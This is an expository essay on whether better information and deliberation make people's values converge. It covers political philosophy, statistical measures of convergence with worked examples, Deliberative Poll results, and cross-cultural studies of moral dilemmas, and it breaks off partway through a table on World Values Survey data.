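# Whether better information and deliberation make people's values converge

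## What it would mean for values to converge

Value convergence is a fall in disagreement about what is important or right, and polarization is a rise in disagreement. Disagreement may fall among all the individuals in a population or between groups, such as the supporters of two parties. One can happen without the other, so anyone who claims convergence has to say which kind they mean. Political theorists, psychologists and survey researchers study both convergence and polarization, and many of them ask whether people who receive better information, or take time to think or talk a matter through, come closer in what they care about or only in what they believe.

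Most real disputes combine disagreements about facts with disagreements about values, and the two have different remedies. If citizens disagree over a carbon tax mainly because they hold different beliefs about its effects, better evidence could settle much of the dispute. But if they agree about the effects, and some care more about the climate in 2100 while others care more about heating bills this winter, further evidence about the effects may not reduce their disagreement.

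### Values, factual beliefs and policy attitudes

A value is something a person considers important or right, together with how much weight they give it against other things. Most disagreements are about the weight. The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer, in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), cite psychological research in which people largely accept the same basic values as legitimate and differ mainly over their priority. Almost everyone values both clean rivers and jobs, for example. Researchers who asked only whether people valued both would find near-unanimity and miss the disagreement over which matters more.

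A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, including what a policy would do. A policy attitude is how strongly a person favours or opposes a policy, and it depends on both their values and their factual beliefs.

Dryzek and Niemeyer show that shared values and shared policy preferences don't always go together, using a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. They describe three camps. The Pragmatists put the needs of the local community first, believe the road serves them, and want to keep it. The Preservationists put the environment first, believe the road damages it, and want the road closed. The Optimists also put the environment first, but they believe the road helps it, for instance because tourism spreads concern for the region, so they want to keep the road. A pollster who asked only about the road would therefore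 group the Optimists with the Pragmatists, who rank their values differently, and not with the Preservationists, who share their leading value.

Disagreement also differs from a clash of interests. *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* (Latham-Gambi, 2020) gives the example of two people who both intend to take the last biscuit. They are in conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks he ought to have it or has a right to it. A shopkeeper who opposes a road closure because it would ruin him may hold the same values as a neighbour who supports it.

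### Two people and one policy

A small calculation makes the distinction exact. Suppose a city proposes to close its centre to cars. The benefit is cleaner air and the cost is lost trade, and each person has a belief about the size of both on a scale from 0 to 10. A person's support for the policy is

support = w × benefit − (1 − w) × cost

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to clean air, and 1 − w is the weight left for trade. In this model w stands for the person's values, the benefit and cost figures are factual beliefs, and the result is the policy attitude. A positive score means support and a negative one opposition.

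Person A has w = 0.7 and person B has w = 0.3. At the start, A believes the benefit is 8 and the cost 4, which gives a score of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4. B believes the benefit is 2 and the cost 8, which gives 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 8 = −5.0, so the gap between them is 9.4. Both then read a study and come to believe that the benefit is 6 and the cost 5. A's score falls to 2.7, B's rises to −1.7, and the gap shrinks to 4.4. Their disagreement about the policy has fallen by more than half, although neither person's values have changed.

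The same study can widen the gap between the same two people if only their starting beliefs are changed. Suppose A, who cares most about the air, had expected the closure to do little for it (4) and hurt trade badly (6), while B, who cares most about trade, had expected it to help the air a great deal (7) and hurt trade little (2). Their scores are then 1.0 and 0.7, so both are mildly in favour. The study again brings their estimates to 6 for air and 5 for trade, and the gap between their scores widens from 0.3 to 4.4.

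| Beliefs | A (w = 0.7) | B (w = 0.3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart at the start | benefit 8, cost 4: score 4.4 | benefit 2, cost 8: score −5.0 | 9.4 |
| Close at the start | benefit 4, cost 6: score 1.0 | benefit 7, cost 2: score 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After the study | benefit 6, cost 5: score 2.7 | benefit 6, cost 5: score −1.7 | 4.4 |

Both stories end with a gap of 4.4 because, once two people hold the same factual beliefs, the gap between them equals the difference in their weights multiplied by the sum of benefit and cost, here 0.4 × 11. Mistaken beliefs had exaggerated the difference in values in the first story and hidden it in the second. Agreeing on the facts can therefore shrink a disagreement or reveal one, depending on the errors people started with.

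A change in policy attitudes therefore does not by itself show a change in values, and neither does a unanimous vote. If the study had put the benefit at 9 and the cost at 2, A and B would both have supported the closure, with scores of 5.7 and 1.3, but the gap between them would still have been 4.4. Their values would converge if, for example, A's weight on clean air fell from 0.7 to 0.5. If both still believed the benefit was 6 and the cost 5, the gap would then drop to 2.2. Researchers can detect such a change only by asking about values directly or by comparing people whose factual beliefs are already alike.

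Real attitudes are more complicated, because people weigh more than two things and their values may affect which studies they trust. The calculation also assumes that the same information produces the same beliefs, which is a strong assumption. According to Bayesian convergence theorems, ideal reasoners who share evidence eventually agree, given suitable starting beliefs. But people who differ over which sources to trust can hear the same testimony and rationally move apart, as Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia explain in *Change My View* (2026). They discuss the US Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony about her allegation of sexual assault. Before the hearing, 42% of the public were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans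 believed Kavanaugh.

### Information, reflection and deliberation

"Better informed and more thoughtful" covers at least three treatments, which need not have the same effect. Information is facts or arguments that a person receives, for instance by reading a briefing. Reflection is a person's own effortful thinking about a question, without discussion. Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against a course of action. The philosopher Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, adds the condition that citizens who deliberate suppose that discussion with others may change their opinions, and so do not treat those opinions as a fixed product of their private interests.

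In the worked example, information acts most directly on the benefit and cost figures. Reflection might change w, if a person notices that the weight she gives to clean air in one case does not fit what she says about another. Deliberation could change either the figures or w, because other people supply both facts and reasons for caring about them. It also puts her among people whose approval she may want, which is mostly absent when she reads and thinks alone.

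Many well-known studies combine information, reflection and discussion. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, have them discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again in private. If opinions change, researchers cannot tell from the poll alone whether the reading, the thinking or the talking changed them. A control group of comparable people who only answer the surveys helps to rule out the week's news as the cause. Researchers need experiments that vary reading, thinking and talking one at a time to separate their effects.

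### Why some philosophers expect agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas grounds morality in the practice of arguing about it. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, describes moral discussion as a shared inquiry "where nothing coerces anyone except the force of the better argument". Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, lists what this requires: nobody with something relevant to contribute is shut out, everyone has an equal chance to speak, speakers mean what they say, and no pressure from outside or inside the discussion affects the result. For Habermas, a moral norm is valid only if it "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". He distinguishes this acceptance, which comes from being convinced by reasons, from signing a contract for one's own advantage.

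Habermas's expectation is narrower than his best-known phrase suggests. It covers norms for how people treat one another, such as human rights. He considers attempts by members of a modern, pluralistic society to work out a common picture of the good life "doomed to failure". At most, he gives grounds to hope that A and B could both accept a fair rule for handling the difference between 0.7 and 0.3. He does not predict that they will meet somewhere in the middle. No actual meeting fully satisfies his conditions, so a town hall that ends in uproar does not refute him.

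The philosopher Michael Smith once defended a bolder claim. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people would converge in what they want if they were fully rational, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires. According to his retelling in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), people who reason about ethics adjust their principles and particular judgments until the two fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Arguments change their beliefs about what is desirable, and in a coherent person desires change too. Smith thought that with better arguments and more sensitive reasoners, everyone would approach the same end point.

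Part of Smith's evidence was historical. He wrote that "moral argument tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows". Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes this passage and doubts that the record supports it. He replies that much of the moral argument that produced consensus in the past contained factual and logical errors, addressed people in no position to object, or came from speakers who were persuasive for reasons other than the merits of their case. Often the parties already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. To make the historical case, Smith would need examples of radically different cultures coming to agree for the right reasons. Sobel also asks how specific the agreement has to be. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but agreement that general would not settle any moral dispute.

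Smith himself has since withdrawn the argument, on different grounds. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, one a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Each brings his own views into reflective equilibrium, examines the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. We could tell which of them had reasoned badly only if we already knew which moral view was right, which their convergence was meant to establish. Smith now calls the book's attempt "a failure". He still holds that all reflective agents are under the same moral requirements, but he now derives those requirements from an account of what it is to be an agent, rather than from what people would come to agree on through argument.

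### Why others expect disagreement to last

Rawls thinks free institutions lead people to disagree about values. He calls a person's overall religious, philosophical or moral outlook a comprehensive doctrine, and says of a democratic society that a plurality of conflicting but reasonable doctrines "is the normal result of its culture of free institutions". On the basis of these doctrines, citizens "cannot reach agreement or even approach mutual understanding". Ignorance and selfishness affect politics, but Rawls thinks people would disagree even without them, because evidence is often complex and conflicting, concepts are vague, and people with different life experiences weigh the same considerations differently. The last of these is the difference between A's 0.7 and B's 0.3, and Rawls thinks free and open discussion will often fail to remove it.

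Rawls does expect another kind of agreement, in which reasonable citizens can accept a constitutional democracy and give one another reasons that each might accept as a free and equal citizen. Even then, he notes, citizens whose conceptions of justice contain the same political values may balance them differently, so they decide by voting.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats persistent disagreement as part of politics. He defines the circumstances of politics as the combination of "the felt need … for a common framework or decision or course of action" and disagreement about what it should be. Latham-Gambi, who quotes the definition, compares these circumstances to the conditions that make justice necessary. People need a procedure for making decisions because they disagree, just as they need principles for dividing resources fairly because resources are limited. Waldron thinks political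 philosophers should not wish disagreement away, because citizens have to live and act among many people who will probably never agree with them about what justice requires or which rights people have.

Latham-Gambi considers the need for common action the more fundamental of the two. Two philosophers can leave a disagreement about the nature of justice unresolved, but a city has to either close its centre to cars or leave it open. So even if values never converge, people may have good reason to deliberate, because they still have to reach a decision that those who lose can recognise as their community's own.

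These positions conflict less than they seem to. Habermas and Rawls both expect people to go on disagreeing about the good life, and Waldron takes disagreement as a starting point without measuring how large it is or whether discussion reduces it. Neither they nor the early Smith predict what a few hundred ordinary people will think after a weekend of discussion, which is an empirical question.

### The order of the inquiry

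Judging that evidence requires first settling what is supposed to converge (values, factual beliefs or policy attitudes) and among whom, and then finding a way to measure it. The next step is to establish how far moral judgments already differ between countries and political camps, and whether people's moral commitments are stable enough to serve as a baseline or shift with their politics. Information, reflection and discussion then need to be tested separately, in that order, against suitable comparison groups, with attention to whether the group only talks or must also reach a decision. Where agreement does appear, Sobel's demand requires finding out whether good reasons produced it or people gave way to the others in the room. Those answers make it possible to ask what changes when an AI system supplies the facts or runs the discussion.

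## How to measure convergence, and the measures that mislead

Researchers usually test whether an event brought people's views closer together by asking the same people the same questions before and after it, often on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). How they compare the two sets of answers can determine whether they report convergence, polarization or neither.

### Four measures

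Most studies of disagreement among individuals use the variance. The researcher takes each person's distance from the average answer, squares it, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the number of people:

variance = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

where yᵢ is person i's answer, ȳ the average and n the number of people. The variance is zero when everyone gives the same answer, and squaring the distances gives people at the extremes extra weight. Individuals have converged on a question if the variance of their answers falls from one survey to the next.

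For disagreement between groups, the simplest measure is the distance between their average answers:

gap = |average of group A − average of group B|

The gap between two groups' averages can shrink while the variance across individuals grows. Suppose two Democrats both start at 4 and two Republicans both start at 6, and afterwards each party has one member at 0 and one at 10. The gap between the parties falls from 2 points to zero, but the variance rises from 1.3 to 33.3. According to *Navigating the Future of AI*, a report from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs many Deliberative Polls, users and non-users of AI held closer attitudes towards it after a 2023 forum. That finding concerns the gap between the two groups, so it doesn't show whether individuals in the sample disagreed less. If everyone in both parties moves up two points, neither the gap nor the variance changes.

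Mean reversion measures whether people who started far from the average moved back towards it. If xᵢ is a person's first answer and dᵢ the change from first to second,

mean reversion = −Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]

This is the ordinary correlation between starting score and change, with the sign reversed. A positive figure means that high starting scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise.

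Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), ignores distances and looks only at order. The researcher takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who was more favourable before is still the more favourable one after:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if no two people switch order on the opinion scale, and 0 if half the pairs do. It stays at 1 if everyone moves up by a point, or if everyone's distance from the average halves. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first paper to apply τ to deliberation, and it uses the term "opinion mixing" for the reshuffling that lowers τ.

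### Five people, two ways of coming closer

Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva initially rate the proposal to close a city centre to cars at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. The average is 5. The squared distances from it are 25, 9, 0, 9 and 25, which add up to 68, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 17.

In one possible outcome, which the table calls the squeeze, everyone moves halfway to the average. In the shuffle, the group ends with the same five scores, but different people hold them. (Real surveys usually allow only whole numbers; the halves keep the arithmetic simple.)

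| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Variance | Mean reversion | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 17 | | |
| Squeeze | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Shuffle | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 0.91 | 0 |

The variance falls by three-quarters in both the squeeze and the shuffle, so variance alone can't distinguish them. Mean reversion also differs little between them. But all ten pairs keep their order in the squeeze, while five of the ten reverse it in the shuffle. If Ana and Ben belong to one party and Dan and Eva to another, the gap between the parties starts at 8 points and shrinks to 4 in the squeeze. In the shuffle it shrinks to 1.25, and Ana and Ben's party becomes the one more in favour.

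Goyal and colleagues think the squeeze fits conformity or a statistical artefact, and the shuffle fits people who have reconsidered. The τ values don't fully support that reading, because five people who answered the second survey at random would also produce a τ near 0, and five people equally persuaded by a good argument would produce a τ of 1. To find out why people moved, researchers need other evidence, such as the discussion transcripts that Goyal and colleagues analyse for a different event. These four measures also don't detect subtler kinds of agreement, such as whether people's rankings of several options fit one left-to-right ordering.

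### Two forums and their control groups

Goyal and colleagues applied the measures to two Deliberative Polls that Meta ran with Stanford. The 2022 forum covered bullying and harassment in virtual-reality spaces, and 6,342 deliberators from 32 countries answered 71 opinion questions before and after. The 2023 forum covered AI chatbots, and 1,529 deliberators from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered 44 questions. Participants met online for up to four sessions, usually in groups of 5 to 12, and software moderated the discussion and limited each turn to 45 seconds. The control groups, 6,101 people in 2022 and 1,094 in 2023, only answered the two surveys.

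| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

In the 2022 forum, the deliberators converged less than the controls, who only filled in a questionnaire twice. Variance among the deliberators fell on 61% of the 71 questions and rose on 28. Among the controls, it rose on just 2, each time by less than 1%. Without the controls, the forum would look like a modest success for convergence.

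In 2023 the deliberators converged more than the controls. Their variance fell by over 10% on 20 of the 44 questions, while the controls' variance fell that much on only 6. Goyal and colleagues compare the groups question by question and find a small median difference in both years, with deliberators converging 4.0 percentage points less than controls in 2022 and 1.7 points more in 2023. The forums differed in topic, countries and year, and any of these could explain the reversal.

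In both the 2022 and 2023 forums, deliberation made the change in variance depend more on the question. The controls' changes clustered around a mild fall, with a standard deviation across questions of 3.4 percentage points in 2022 and 3.7 in 2023. For deliberators, the standard deviations were 10.1 and 5.9 points.

Deliberators also changed their order relative to one another more than controls did, but the difference was small. Their τ was lower on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. In 2022, about 65 of every 100 pairs of controls kept their order (τ = 0.296), compared with about 62 of every 100 pairs of deliberators (τ = 0.248). In 2023, the figures were 69 for controls and 66 for deliberators. Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without any deliberation, which suggests that many people had no firm view on topics such as invisible moderators in virtual reality when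 they first answered.

The difference between deliberators and controls is a reliable measure of deliberation's effect only if the two groups were similar to begin with. Goyal and colleagues describe the assignment as random, whereas the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* describes the 2022 controls as a "matching" group. Matching makes groups alike on the traits the organisers check, but people willing to spend a weekend in discussion may also be more willing to change their minds. Random assignment avoids this problem at the start, but it can return if many of those assigned to deliberate don't turn up.

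Some events have no control group, including the one from which Goyal and colleagues take their transcripts. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that America in One Room, a national experiment in the United States, had a control group. Meta's November 2025 forum on AI wearables, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) ran with 319 participants, also had one.

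### Why answering twice brings answers closer

The control group read no briefing and did not meet for discussion, yet the variance of their answers fell on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 98% in 2023. Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for changes that come from taking the same survey repeatedly.

One explanation is that second answers contain less error. A survey answer combines a person's settled opinion with accidents such as a misread question or a hurried click. If the accidents have nothing to do with the opinions,

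variance of answers = variance of opinions + variance of errors

Suppose people's settled opinions have a variance of 6 and the errors in their answers have a variance of 2, so the answers have a variance of 8. Taking the survey makes people think, and they answer more carefully the next time. Their settled opinions don't change, but the variance of the errors drops to 1.5. The variance of the answers therefore falls to 7.5, a drop of 6%, which is about the same as among the controls.

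Some evidence supports this account. *Panel conditioning and scale reliability* (2004) reports that in the British Household Panel Study, people's answers to related political questions became more consistent with one another between the first and second interviews but not after that, and mostly among the least politically engaged. But Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, found little support for it in an Australian panel. Of five attitude measures, two became more valid over time, one became less valid and two did not change. They also found a small rise in socially desirable answers, which could narrow the spread in a less welcome way, by drawing people towards the same respectable reply.

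The controls may also have thought the questions over and moved closer together, or the same news may have reached everyone between the surveys. Whatever the cause, the controls' variance fell by 6 or 7% on the median question in both years, so a 5% fall in a forum with no control group is no evidence that deliberation produces convergence.

### Regression to the mean

Measurement error can also make people with extreme answers appear to moderate, even when the error is as large in the second survey as in the first. Someone whose settled opinion is 8 may answer 10 in the first survey because of error. In the second, the error will probably be smaller or in the opposite direction, and the answer will be closer to 8. Meanwhile, someone else whose opinion is 8 answers 10 by error, so the variance stays the same. But a researcher who follows only the people who began at 10 will see their answers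 become more moderate and may credit the discussion.

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, give a medical example. In many trials of drugs for high blood pressure, patients with the highest initial readings improved most, so researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. The pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

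The same problem affects the mean-reversion score, because the first answer enters the calculation both as the starting point and as part of the change. Suppose the two answers are independent noise with the same variance σ². The covariance between the first answer and the change is then −σ². Their standard deviations are σ and √2·σ, so their correlation is −1/√2, and people who answer at random score about 0.71 for mean reversion. The controls' scores of 0.582 and 0.526 would suggest strong moderation only if the score without moderation were zero. On the median question, deliberators' scores exceeded the controls' by just 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023.

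*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke recovery, recommends examining the ratio of the variances before and after separately from the correlation between the two sets of scores. For opinions, this means measuring whether the spread shrank and whether people kept their relative positions, instead of relying on a single score that combines the two.

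Surveying people more than twice would further help to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. *Detecting Cultural Change* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) describes an analysis of 183 variables from a US survey that re-interviewed the same adults between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the variables showed no evidence of lasting change in individuals, and most of the rest showed only weak evidence. Adults' answers mostly fluctuated around a settled disposition, so a survey at the end of a weekend of deliberation could record a temporary change.

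### The ends of the scale

Someone who answers 10, the top of the scale, and then becomes more convinced can only answer 10 again, so the survey can only record changes toward the middle. In a master's thesis, *The Geometry of Belief Change*, Epstein (2025) examined about 70,000 repeated answers from three studies and found that people tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale, by more than regression to the mean would predict. Most of those answers come from a study that showed people facts between the surveys, so they don't cleanly test what happens when people simply answer twice.

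The ends of the scale can also make a parallel shift look like convergence. Suppose that, on a scale whose top is 10, one group averages 9.5 and another 6, and both hear evidence that would move them up 2 points if they had room. The first group stops at 10, the second reaches 8, and the gap shrinks from 3.5 to 2. A control group doesn't correct for this, because its members never heard the evidence. Researchers can reduce the problem by wording questions so that few people start near either end.

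The percentage of people in favour does not show how far apart people's answers are. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that in the 2022 forum, support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. The average answer rose from 6.8 to 7.3. The percentage counts everyone who crosses into support, even by a single point, so it can rise while the remaining opponents become more strongly opposed.

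### Missing opinions and the wrong questions

Variance and τ require a number from each person in both surveys, so Goyal and colleagues leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either. The share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among the 2022 deliberators and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. Deliberation helped people form opinions, but the measures exclude these new opinions.

Even if newcomers make up only 4% of the total, they could noticeably increase the spread if their answers are extreme. Suppose the other answers have an average of 5 and a variance of 8, and the newcomers split evenly between 0 and 10. The variance then rises to about 8.7, an increase of 8.5%, which would outweigh the median fall of 4.0% in the 2022 forum. This example is close to a worst case, and newcomers might equally well give answers near the middle. Researchers can check by reporting the spread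 with and without them.

The forums asked about policies, so their results are evidence about policy attitudes. This is their most serious limit for a question about values. The 2022 agenda included video capture, automatic speech detection, and visible and invisible moderators. The deliberators also gained about ten percentage points on nine knowledge questions, so their attitudes may have changed because they learned facts, as those of the two citizens in the car-free city did, with no change in values.

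To measure values more directly, a survey could ask how much weight privacy should have relative to protection from abuse, or ask everyone to assume the same facts: "Suppose recording would halve harassment. Would you accept it?" Some people will not believe the supposition, but differences in belief will affect fewer of the answers.

### A short checklist

Anyone who reads that a discussion brought people together can ask:

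- Did the questions concern values, facts or policies?
- Who came closer, individuals (variance) or named groups (gap)?
- How much did the same figure change in a control group, and did chance decide who joined it?
- Did people start so near one end of the scale that they could move in only one direction?
- What happened to those who began or ended with no opinion?
- Did people keep their order, and did they keep it more or less than the controls did?

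## How far moral judgments differ between countries, and whether the gap is closing

Researchers can compare values across countries by inventing a case and specifying its facts, so that differences in factual belief don't distort the comparison. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people only by causing the death of another. The researchers tell respondents who will live and who will die under each choice, so differences between the answers mostly reflect how people weigh the lives and the act of killing.

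### Three dilemmas in 42 countries

Between 2017 and 2019, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues presented three moral dilemmas to 70,000 visitors to a website for their paper *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). In each, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a man can save them, but one other person will die if he does.

- In Switch, he can divert the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
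- In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the car saves them only because it hits the one person and stops.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into the car's path, and the collision will slow the car.

On average across the 42 countries, 81% of people endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. People everywhere seem to find a killing harder to accept when the rescue depends on the victim's body, and harder still when someone has to push the victim by hand.

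Acceptance varied a good deal between countries. Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan. But the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing Asian ones, so comparing only these three exaggerates the difference between East and West. Within Asia, acceptance was highest in Vietnam, Israel and Turkey and lowest in Japan, Taiwan and China. The difference in acceptance between Loop and Footbridge also varied, even among the countries with the most respondents, whereas the difference between Switch and Loop was much the same in all of those countries.

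Awad and colleagues think the shared order comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. A cultural norm could be just as widespread, since every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide. Either way, the pattern resembles the one Dryzek and Niemeyer describe, in which people recognise the same considerations but weigh them differently.

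It is less clear why the weights differ. Awad and colleagues found that people were more accepting of the sacrifice in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the link held after they adjusted for individualism, national income and religiosity. Earlier experiments had shown that people place less trust in those who endorse the sacrifice, and someone who can't easily replace lost friends has more reason to avoid that distrust. Those experiments took place in Western countries, so the explanation assumes that people elsewhere react the same way. Among Asian countries alone, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but the reported p-values imply that they were based on only six countries.

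If this explanation is right, some of the difference between countries may lie in what people are willing to say. Awad and colleagues allow that social pressure may either stop people from voicing an unpopular view or make the view unthinkable to them.

The visitors were also unrepresentative of their countries. Among the roughly 20,000 who gave details about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Young graduates in Seoul and Stockholm may resemble each other more than the general populations of South Korea and Sweden do, which would hide differences between the countries. The site may also have attracted different sorts of people in different places, which would make the countries look more different than they are.

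### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The same website began as a game about self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a car's brakes fail and the user decides whether it should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. The game varied nine features of the crash, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

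Each crash varied several features at once, so the researchers estimated each feature's effect by averaging over the others. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', which means that users who had to choose between the two spared the young about three times in four. Almost 500,000 users also gave their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these reversed any preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, but the tendency was stronger among women.

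The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America and places with some French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where the preference for sparing humans over pets was also weaker. Because the researchers first rescaled the nine preferences to count equally, including any on which countries hardly differ, the clusters show which countries resemble one another but not much about how far apart they are.

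After discussion, a group may decide against a preference that most people share. In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between victims based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

### Force and intention

Many people who visit a website about moral dilemmas already know this family of cases, which philosophers call the trolley problem. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, and excluded anyone familiar with such dilemmas from their main analysis. Each participant judged one case about a trolley and one about a speedboat, rating the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

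In some versions the agent had to use physical strength to kill the one person. Requiring physical strength lowered the average rating in the trolley cases by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern and 0.59 in Western ones. The effect also appeared in the speedboat cases, so it doesn't depend on the trolley story.

Bago and colleagues also asked whether physical force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. In Western countries it did, by 1.23 points in the trolley cases. The Southern figure was 1.00, with evidence just short of the threshold they had set in advance, and in the East they found no clear effect. The Eastern sample, 323 people after exclusions against a planned 1,800, is too small to establish a cultural difference in how people combine the two moral considerations. When the researchers included the excluded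 participants, they found strong evidence of the effect in the East as well, though only for the trolley cases. Eastern participants were also about twice as likely as Western ones to find the dilemmas confusing (19% against 9%), and the speedboat story was originally written for Americans.

The exclusions removed 81% of the sample from a study meant to represent many cultures. The remaining participants were still mostly young, educated and online.

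### Intentions in small-scale societies

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, compared people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine with people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and horticulturalists. Participants heard short stories about theft, physical harm, poisoning and broken food taboos, in which someone acted either on purpose or in some other way, such as by accident. They then judged how bad the action was, what others would think of the person, and whether the person deserved reward or punishment.

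People in Los Angeles and Ukraine gave intentions substantial weight, while people on Yasawa, in Fiji, judged deliberate and accidental acts about equally. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on intention in large industrial societies may reflect fairly recent cultural norms rather than something inherent in human moral judgment. This disagreement about intention would be deeper than the one over trolleys, because one society would give almost no weight to a consideration that another treats as central.

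The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubts that the different answers reflect different values. The Yasawans gave almost every act the same mild rating, at the middle of a five-point scale, and may have thought this was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story took place between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another and many consider stealing from tourist resorts more acceptable than stealing from fellow villagers. In reply, Barrett defended the data as a record of variation that others could try to explain, but conceded that some, much or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. The study is therefore good evidence that answers differ between societies, but weaker evidence that values do.

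Small-scale societies also differ from one another. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, while *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports a weaker preference for the greater good in the Yalimo valley of Papua than in Canada.

### Four decades of the World Values Survey

None of these studies can show whether the differences are shrinking, because each recorded a single period. Many social theorists expected the differences to shrink. In the simplest version of modernization theory, trade, industry and education would spread individualist values from the West to everyone else. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that prosperity had to come first, because people who feel secure care less about obedience and more about self-expression. Others, including the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt, expected countries to modernize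 in different ways and stay different.

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested these predictions with the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures to 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves up to 2022. Some ask whether divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes is ever justifiable. Others ask which qualities are most important for children to learn, and allow at most five choices from a list so that respondents have to prioritize.

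The calculation has three steps. First, they put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

rescaled answer = (answer − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

They then averaged each country's answers to each question in each wave, and used the standard deviation to measure how much those averages differed between countries. As a check, they also measured how far each country's averages were from the median country's.

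Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, the standard deviation rose by 141% for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Countries diverged most on emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. Average support for these values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

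The averages for particular countries show several different kinds of movement.

| Question | Countries | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience important in children | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 → 31 points |
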